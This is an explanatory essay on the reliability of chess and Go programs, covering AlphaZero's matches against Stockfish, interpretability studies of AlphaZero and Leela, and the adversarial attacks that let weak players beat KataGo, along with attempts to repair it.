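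Further matches tested the objections separately. According to DeepMind, AlphaZero's results against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, close to Stockfish 9, were almost identical to those in the main match, so the age of the 2017 version mattered little. One participant in the forum discussion suggested a possible reason. Stockfish's developers measure progress against similar engines, and an improvement of 50 or 100 points against those may be smaller against a different type of opponent.

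The opening book made more difference. With one, Stockfish won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero played Black, though not enough to win the match. AlphaZero also had a small handicap when Stockfish used the book. Because the book always chose the same moves, DeepMind avoided duplicate games by making AlphaZero pick at random among opening moves whose estimated value was within one percentage point of the best. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero lost some games as a result.

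The best answer to the hardware objection came from matches in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish scored higher only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Cutting a program's time to a tenth has about the same effect as running it on a machine a tenth as fast, so hardware could explain the result only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage. DeepMind (2018) compared each of AlphaZero's four chips to an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card sold to the public, although the designs are too different for an exact comparison.

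AlphaZero looked weakest when it could not choose its own openings. DeepMind had it play 100 games from each of the 50 positions used in the 2016 TCEC superfinal, half of them with Black. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes these details from the paper's supplement. AlphaZero won that match overall but struggled with Black. It lost one game in 22 moves after the prescribed opening led to a sharp line of the French Defence, in which Black wins a pawn but comes under attack. AlphaZero had played the French less and less often against itself during training. One game proves little, and many of the prescribed positions favour one side, but a player's results in positions it chooses are a poor guide to how it would do in those it avoids.

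### What outsiders could not check

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so everyone else had to rely on its account of the matches. In 2017 it published ten games, all AlphaZero wins. Camacho-Collados complained that scientific papers customarily show a system's weaknesses as well. In 2018 DeepMind published 210 games, including losses, but these were a small part of the total and came from the main match and the TCEC openings. The matches DeepMind had added to answer its critics included one against a newer version of Stockfish and one against Stockfish with an opening book. When a forum user asked for those games, Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's programmers, answered in *Alphazero news* that the paper included only data supporting its main claims.

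Lai, writing as matthewlai (2018) in the same thread, also said there would be no program to download because the code depended on Google's internal systems and releasing it would take a lot of work for little scientific value. He thought the ideas mattered more than the implementation, and DeepMind had published "almost-runnable pseudo-code" so that others could rebuild the program.

Others were already doing so. In December 2017 Romstad had suggested that volunteers with a large network of computers might manage it, and in January 2018 a group led by Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, released Leela Chess Zero. Volunteers' computers generated its training games, as DeepMind's TPUs had done for AlphaZero. In May 2019, Leela beat Stockfish by 53½ to 46½ in the TCEC superfinal. The match was played on the organisers' computers, and anyone could download both programs.

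Leela's win over Stockfish is better evidence for DeepMind's method than either of DeepMind's own matches, because it shows that a program trained by self-play could beat the best conventional engine under conditions DeepMind didn't choose. It can't confirm the 2017 and 2018 scores, because Leela is a different program and played a later version of Stockfish on different hardware.

Another test came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their own engine. They had no reason to favor DeepMind, a competitor, and they kept the network because it won more games. Silver and colleagues had been right that a network could evaluate chess positions better than a hand-written formula.

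The AlphaZero team also questioned the belief that alpha-beta search was best for chess. They argued in their 2017 preprint that a network sometimes makes large errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so the errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can let the largest error decide the move. Stockfish later combined a small, fast network with alpha-beta search and has won every TCEC superfinal since, so even if the danger is real, it didn't stop this combination from becoming the strongest.

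### What to settle before the first game

The right conditions for a match between two programs depend on what the organisers want to find out. To show which program gives a chess player the best analysis, each side should have its usual opening book, tablebases and time management, on hardware that the player could buy. A researcher testing whether learning from self-play works might prefer to leave out the books. Lai defended games from the normal starting position as "more scientifically pure". DeepMind's 2017 conditions suited a test of self-play, but most chess players took the score to show which program was better for analysis.

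The opponent's developers should approve its version and settings. Romstad would surely not have approved 1 GB of memory. The organisers should also set the hardware, openings, number of games and scoring method in advance, and promise to publish every game. Otherwise the side running the match can try several set-ups and report the one it likes, and readers can't tell. The 2018 rerun avoided some of this suspicion by using the 2016 TCEC settings, which other people had chosen for a different contest.

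The choice of opening book shows why testers and critics have to agree on terms before a match. Lai said DeepMind could find no book that would satisfy everyone. He expected critics to search whichever book it chose for a bad line and then claim DeepMind had picked the book because of it. DeepMind settled on a book that Stockfish had generated. If the critics had chosen the book before the match, they could hardly have complained about it afterwards.

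## Looking inside AlphaZero for reasons

AlphaZero's match results gave chess players good reason to trust its moves, but no way to tell which of its evaluations were wrong. Someone who could find the network's reasons for an evaluation might be able to reject moves based on bad reasons. She might also find positions that the network evaluates wrongly before anyone lost a game because of them. Several groups of researchers have looked for such reasons inside AlphaZero and Leela.

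### Human chess concepts in the network

AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into 16,384 new ones, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the move probabilities and the estimated result. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its activations might have been unrelated to the things chess players think about.

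In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to find out. A probe is a small, separate formula that researchers train to predict some fact about a position from one layer's activations. Theirs was a weighted sum:

prediction = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *z*'s are the activations, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to bring the predictions close to the right answers. A penalty on the weights keeps the probe simple by pushing most of them to zero. The probe needs to be simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

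The right answers came from computer code. The team used parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took the positions from human games, and for concepts with a numerical score they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They graded these probes by

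*r*² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe)/(squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0.

The team repeated this for every layer and at many points during training, which lasted a million steps. Many concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000. The probe for Stockfish's total score did badly for the first 16,000 steps, but by step 64,000 its *r*² exceeded 0.75 at the tenth layer. Concepts developed in much the same way when the team trained AlphaZero a second time. For many concepts, a probe trained on the raw description of the position did worse, so the network had partly computed the concept.

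A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. The probe may also have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept. For example, a probe for danger to the king might be responding to an enemy queen nearby. It would do well on positions from ordinary games, where the two often occur together, and fail on positions where only one is present. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

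The scores are also averages over positions from human games, so, like an Elo rating, they can hide failures in rare positions.

The probes' largest errors included 12 cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this, because its search plays out pending captures before scoring. AlphaZero's search doesn't extend captures in this way, so its network has to account for them.

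### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

These probes could only find concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that chess players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that the search favoured with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights **v** such that, at every step,

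**v** · **z**(favoured line) ≥ **v** · **z**(rejected line)

where **z** stands for the activations. These weights pick out something that the favoured line has more of. (To find things that AlphaZero avoids, the team reversed the inequality.) Most of the resulting "concepts" were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of the network that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether the concept's weights could be reconstructed more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, using 17,184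 positions of each kind. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts. The novelty test is indirect, and an idea that strong players know well could still pass it.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players:

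| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles over all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

If each player had the same number of puzzles at every stage, the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. If the grandmasters had not improved, luck would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in 25, though this calculation assumes that all the answers are independent.

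The study had no control group, so the improvement may have causes other than luck or learning. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have noticed AlphaZero's general preferences and guessed accordingly. A group that took both tests but studied something else in between would have helped test these possibilities. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another.

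In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5 so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen in one of the later lines. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

This is a real explanation of a move, and the grandmaster could check it by playing through the lines. But the study's scores can't show that AlphaZero's ideas were sound, because answers were scored against AlphaZero's own moves.

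### Looking ahead without a search

To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see what happens to the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off the search, so any calculation of future moves had to happen inside the network. This version of Leela is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

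Researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chose the knight move merely because it looked promising, the activations for h4 should not matter much to that choice.

In the experiment, called activation patching, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions, then ran it on the original again, this time replacing the activations for a single square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the right move became much less probable, the original activations for that square must have held information needed to find that move.

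They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right move. Replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10. For a move that started at 50%, this means

*p* = 1/(1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

They then excluded that square, the square of the first move and the square they had altered, and took the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. The average reduction was only 0.55, which would lower the move's probability from 50% to 37%.

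The team also found a pathway that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this pathway to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

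So Leela's network does look ahead in some positions. But the puzzles were unusually hard ones that it had solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of calculation up to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, which seemed to be near the limit. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The pathway that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved.

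This is a better reason for trust than a match result alone. A network that calculates should handle unfamiliar positions better than one that only recognises familiar patterns, provided it plays the moves it calculates.

### Right answers that the network discarded

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which ended in checkmate.

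They repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as before. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move. The late layers seemed to favour safer moves. To test this, the researchers shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so favouring safer moves was sometimes right.

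The full engine rarely has this fault when it has time to search. With the search settings used in training, the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. A consistency check like those of Fluri and colleagues would also have caught most of the errors without examining the network's internals, because in 97.0% of these puzzles Leela's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move its policy preferred.

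*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces a single error in more detail. The researchers gave a newer Leela network a position in which White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network assigned this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The researchers broke the network's activations down into simpler components and found one that responded to White's pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the checkmate. Switching off that component raised the probability of the winning move to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They suggest that the network gave too much weight to defence, but they demonstrated this in only one position.

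### Did anyone find a blind spot this way?

None of these studies found a weakness before it showed up in a program's moves. Sandmann and colleagues started from puzzles that Leela got wrong, and the error that Lin and colleagues traced was already visible in its move probabilities. Researchers have done less of this work on Go. According to Sandmann and colleagues, a 2023 study read the predictions of each layer in the Go program Leela Zero, but measured only how much they differed. Researchers checked KataGo for unusual activations on circular groups of stones only after opponents had used such groups to beat it.

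These methods make it hard to find a weakness before it shows up in play. Researchers use activation patching to explain an output they have already chosen to study. Breaking a network into components could in principle reveal an unknown fault, but Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of the components they found. To guarantee good play in unseen positions, researchers would have to know how all the components interact in every position that could arise. Finding one sound mechanism isn't enough, since Leela's look-ahead was working even in the puzzles Leela got wrong.

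Testing a program on unfamiliar positions is much easier than examining its activations, and it can also reveal weaknesses. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network rated 2750 at standard chess whose play drops closer to amateur level when the pieces start on shuffled squares.

Engine developers have also improved their programs without waiting for explanations. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, but describes the behaviour of modern engines as "opaque even to experts".

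Explanations can help testers decide where to look for errors next. Those testing Leela's policy now have a reason to start with sacrifices, especially when the engine has little time to search. The composed puzzle that Leela failed to solve in 2021 also depended on giving up a piece, though Leela used an older network then, and nobody has shown that it failed for the same reason.

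## KataGo's blind spot: a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak player

The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and Go players began using it to practise and to evaluate their games. In 2022, researchers at the research organisation FAR AI and their colleagues trained a small program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though novices could beat the small program. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary from FAR AI, quotes Lee Sedol as calling programs like KataGo an "entity that cannot be defeated".

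Wang and colleagues call this kind of player an adversarial policy. It trains only to beat one fixed opponent and may otherwise play badly. They wanted to know whether a program that is very strong on average is also reliable in the worst case, and they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits per move and is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player at 512 visits. The estimate is rough because it combines results between several programs, but the main tests used 4,096 visits, which leaves a wide margin.

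### Training against a frozen opponent

AlphaZero and KataGo learned by self-play. Wang's team trained an adversary by having it play against a KataGo whose parameters never changed, a method they called victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The team also changed the adversary's search, much as Timbers and colleagues did in their attack on AlphaZero. A program like KataGo searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does, which doesn't help a player find the opponent's mistakes. When the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it ran the position through KataGo's network and picked a move at random, weighted by the network's move probabilities.

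Suppose a trap wins if KataGo answers at point A and loses if it answers at point B. An ordinary search would reject the trap because it assumes KataGo will play the better move, B. But if KataGo's network gives A a probability of 90%, the adversary's search will give the trap a 90% chance of winning.

This leaves out KataGo's own search, which might find B after all. Simulating that search in full would have multiplied the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits, and the simpler version turned out to be good enough.

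Training the adversary required running arbitrary positions through KataGo's network, but not access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a private copy of a program has this much access, and KataGo is free to download. The method also needs an opponent that doesn't adapt during training. A human who kept losing in the same odd way would change how he played long before the training finished.

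The adversary's network started with random parameters, so it would have lost every game to a strong KataGo and had no wins to learn from. The team first trained it against an early, weak version, which they could do because KataGo's whole training history is public. They moved on to a later version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary also learned to predict details such as who would end up owning each point on the board, which allowed it to learn from lost games too.

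### The pass attack and the argument about scoring

The first version of the paper, in November 2022, described an attack that depended on how Go games end. A player with no useful move may pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary took one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones there. KataGo passed without capturing those stones, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

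The adversary won because the game was scored under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard in computer Go, which count an empty area for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary's scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while its own corner counted in full.

Against KataGo without search, the attack won 99.9% of games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. But the attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

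Many Go players were unimpressed. Human players end a game by agreeing on which stones could not survive and removing them before counting, and by that convention KataGo had won easily. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, a 2023 post on the community site MetaFilter, some in the Go community dismissed the draft because it seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules. A commenter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called it an abuse of technicalities but later added that the matter was less clear-cut. In xutw21's Reddit thread about the paper, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who later joined the team, asked whether KataGo's training had given it any way to know that it must capture dead stones before passing.

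Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and that their form of the Tromp-Taylor rules was at least as common in its training as any other. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo finish games the way humans do. KataGo therefore lost under rules it had trained on and was set to follow, which makes the result fair. But the critics were right that the result mattered little to someone who used KataGo, with search, to study human games.

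The team's better answer was to block the trick by changing KataGo's code, so that it could pass only when its only remaining moves were inside completely safe territory. The patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits, and it beat the pass adversary in all 1,600 test games. The team then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched version.

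The patch had a weakness of its own. Some positions contain a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo couldn't pass, and in a side experiment one adversary learned to exploit this. That adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo, so the team tested its main adversary against both versions.

### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group running out of liberties can escape by connecting to other stones of its colour or capturing some of the stones around it.

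The new adversary began by building a small group in an area that KataGo dominated. KataGo surrounded the group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. The ring was trapped between the small group inside and the stones outside, but KataGo kept playing elsewhere until the adversary had filled the ring's liberties and captured it.

Pelrine goes through one such game in *Game analysis*. The adversary's opening was so poor that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20 the adversary started its small group, which was hopeless by normal standards. From move 74 it spent more than a hundred moves slowly surrounding KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them with a simple move that Pelrine thought even someone who had played for a few months might find.

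Wang and colleagues tested this adversary, at 600 visits per move, against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games in the last row, luck leaves a good deal of room:

95% range = 0.72 ± 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/50), or about 0.60 to 0.84

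Even the low end of that range means KataGo loses most of its games at a setting where each move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer.

KataGo's estimates gave its users no warning. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. To rule out that the adversary was simply a stronger Go program trained with less computation, the team had weak players face it. *Human games* shows that Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. On KGS, a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It chose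 its moves there as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though the team doubted that a better model of those opponents would have helped much.

An Elo rating based only on its games against KataGo would have been absurd:

Elo lead over KataGo = 400 · log₁₀(0.973/0.027) ≈ 623

Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this kind of cycle. Adding the adversary's lead over KataGo to KataGo's lead over people would put the adversary more than 1,200 Elo points above the best human player.

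### Why more search did not save KataGo

More search helped KataGo up to a point. Pelrine picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each the last position from which it could still have won. When the search was increased to 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of them.

But those games were against an earlier adversary, which had never trained against more than 256 visits. In a sample of 25 games against each version, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it when the opponent was the finished adversary, compared with 6.4 for the earlier one. If the search stops before the capture, it ends in positions that the network misjudges in the same way as the current one. Because these errors all favour the same side, they don't cancel out in the way AlphaZero's developers had argued errors do when a search averages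 many evaluations.

The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### A count that goes round in circles

Wu gave his fullest explanation in his replies to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong essay about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines the information at a point with that of its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty travels one step per layer. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is three and a stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes four on to the west.

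This way of counting liberties works for a group that branches like a tree, because a total can never return to where it started. In a ring, a total can go round twice and count five liberties as ten, which makes the group look safe. Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear in nearly every game the network plays.

The essay's author doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo handles many other problems in which a surrounding group shares liberties with the stones inside it. Wu replied that those problems supported his view. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged it. He was over 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

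Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in the network's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. At layer 26 of about 40, a few sets of activations differed between the two positions across the entire board. The same sets differed between this KataGo and a later version that Wu had trained on ring positions. In a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions, these activations showed no unusual differences.

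These activations clearly have something to do with rings, but the team warned that the error might begin earlier, since the two versions of KataGo already differed sharply from around layer 21. The team also only compared activations. Unlike Jenner and colleagues in their work on Leela, they did not replace activations to see whether KataGo's judgment improved.

### People learned to do it too

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself, without a computer's help. He is a 6-dan amateur, which the LessWrong essay compares to an international master in chess, so he is very strong but well below the top professionals. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked program on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with a nine-stone start would practically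 never lose to any human or program.

He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. He had his inner group by move 36, and by move 95 KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives step-by-step instructions for the method and tells readers not to worry if they seem to have too few liberties to win the race to capture, because the program will play elsewhere instead of fighting. The Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated the attack on YouTube in April 2023.

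Pelrine had a strategy he could adapt to the program's moves, rather than a memorised game to replay. He could use it without a computer, although discovering it had taken a great deal of computing.

### Other programs had the same fault

The team also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). One reader of the LessWrong essay took these low win rates as a sign that only KataGo had the problem.

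Tony Wang disagreed. He calculated that a human who scored 3.5% against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world, but this adversary had lost to Wang himself. It had also won those games with the same attack, while planning as though it were facing KataGo. Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits. Wu added that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on ring positions, and all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. The reader withdrew the objection.

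Wu's test is the most worrying for anyone who relies on these programs to judge positions. A player who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a ring and checked it with Leela Zero would have got the same wrong answer. Different developers built the programs, but both used the same type of network and training method.

### Three years in public

Go players had used KataGo for over three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Wu estimated that large rings whose stones aren't already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than one in a thousand games. Among professionals, a notable case makes the Go news once every few years. A player who wants to produce one on purpose has to give KataGo most of the board, which nobody trying to play well would do.

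KataGo's training games had the same gap. It trained on about 57 million games, so even if only one in 10,000 contained a large ring, there would have been more than 5,000 examples. Apparently that was too few for training to favour a more complicated way of counting.

People already knew of other failures in Go programs. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on stones that may be far away. Most beginners learn ladders early, but networks misjudge them even with thousands of search visits, so Wu added a hand-written ladder calculation to KataGo's input. He also added liberty counts for groups, because programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. For an extremely complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, he added many variations to the training.

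The team also built a position by hand in which Black wins simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, could fix its mistakes with ladders and the Flying Dagger opening because players had run into them and complained. Nobody had reason to complain about its mistakes with rings of stones until a program searching for ways to beat KataGo found them. Wu then began training KataGo on ring positions, with mixed success.

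### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

The LessWrong essay first appeared as *Go has been un-solved*. Readers objected that nobody had solved Go the way Schaeffer's team solved checkers. The author changed the title but kept the claim that the best programs are probably not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them.

One reader replied that people had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found with about a tenth of the computing work that went into KataGo. The author compared this to a challenger using an engine to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then winning with it, and said the challenger would still have beaten Carlsen.

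The reader then argued that if the challenger could question a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable who had won. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of variations, so the challenger would have to learn some general idea and apply it at the board, which is what people ordinarily mean by learning to play. But the author doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, however long a computer searched for it.

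The result is strange because a champion may lose to a prepared opponent, but not to one who plays like a beginner for the rest of the game, and wouldn't fall for the same trick 14 times out of 15. Still, KataGo does as well as ever against opponents who try to play well. The attack is not evidence about those games, so a professional who studies an ordinary position with KataGo has little reason to trust it less.

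Wu and Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, both now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave said that his team now writes "typically superhuman", and Wu called the strongest programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Wu's wording is more exact because it separates average strength from worst-case reliability. KataGo's record was a good measure of its average strength but gave very little evidence of its worst-case reliability. Lee's "entity that cannot be defeated" was a false claim about the worst case.

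## Attempts to repair KataGo

Go players who know about the ring attack can easily stop it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent finishes surrounding the ring from outside. Even novices can do this, so it was reasonable to hope that KataGo would learn it from examples.

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he wrote by hand, based on the original attacker's strategy. KataGo played both sides from there and learned from the results. When players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

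After the original attacker stopped winning, Wang and colleagues resumed its training against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had trained on rings for five months. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. This was about half the success rate of the original attack, but still far too high for an opponent that is otherwise weak at Go.

### What would count as a repair

Largely the same team later tested this repair and two others. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three definitions of robustness to judge them by.

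A system is *human-robust* if an ordinary person could not improve its results by making some of its decisions. Suppose an all-knowing observer chooses when a human takes over from KataGo during a game. The human has no hindsight and only ordinary skill, a standard borrowed from patent law. KataGo isn't human-robust if the human would consistently and intentionally do much better than it would. The observer chooses the moments because the human would otherwise have to foresee KataGo's blunders. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to protect them from this kind of attack, but they stop doing it as they improve.

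*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack:

robustness at level *p* = the least computation that can train an opponent to win at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its games

The opponent may use no more compute per move than the program it attacks. A successful attack sets only an upper limit on robustness, since someone may find another that needs less training. The original attacker won 97% of its games after training that Tseng and colleagues estimate took about 10% as much compute as KataGo's (Wang's team had estimated 14%). KataGo's robustness at the 3% level was therefore at most about a tenth of its own training compute. At the 50% level, no program's robustness can exceed its own training compute, because anyone who repeats the training gets an opponent that wins half the games.

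*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it improves much more slowly against the attacker, extra search does little to correct its mistakes.

### Two more years of ring positions

The team trained new attackers against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. Between those dates, Wu trained KataGo on positions from the attackers that had beaten the December network.

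| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's training, as a share of KataGo's | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Ring | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
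| May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network in the table faced a different attacker, so the table doesn't show that KataGo got worse between December and May. The May 2024 attacker induced a larger, oblong ring.

The cost column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one was built on. The last attacker's total was 3,671 days on one graphics processor, but 3,378 of those went into the attacker that beat the May 2023 network. Adapting it to the May 2024 network took only 293 more. KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 days on the same kind of processor, although only a small part of that was spent on rings.

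### The gift attack

One of the attackers that beat the December 2023 network learned to make KataGo give away two stones, and won without a ring. Tseng and colleagues had started its training from an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet discovered rings, hoping it would find something different.

The attack uses a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. But superko forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker arranges the position so that this exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Giving up the two stones wouldn't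 have helped KataGo even if recapturing had been legal.

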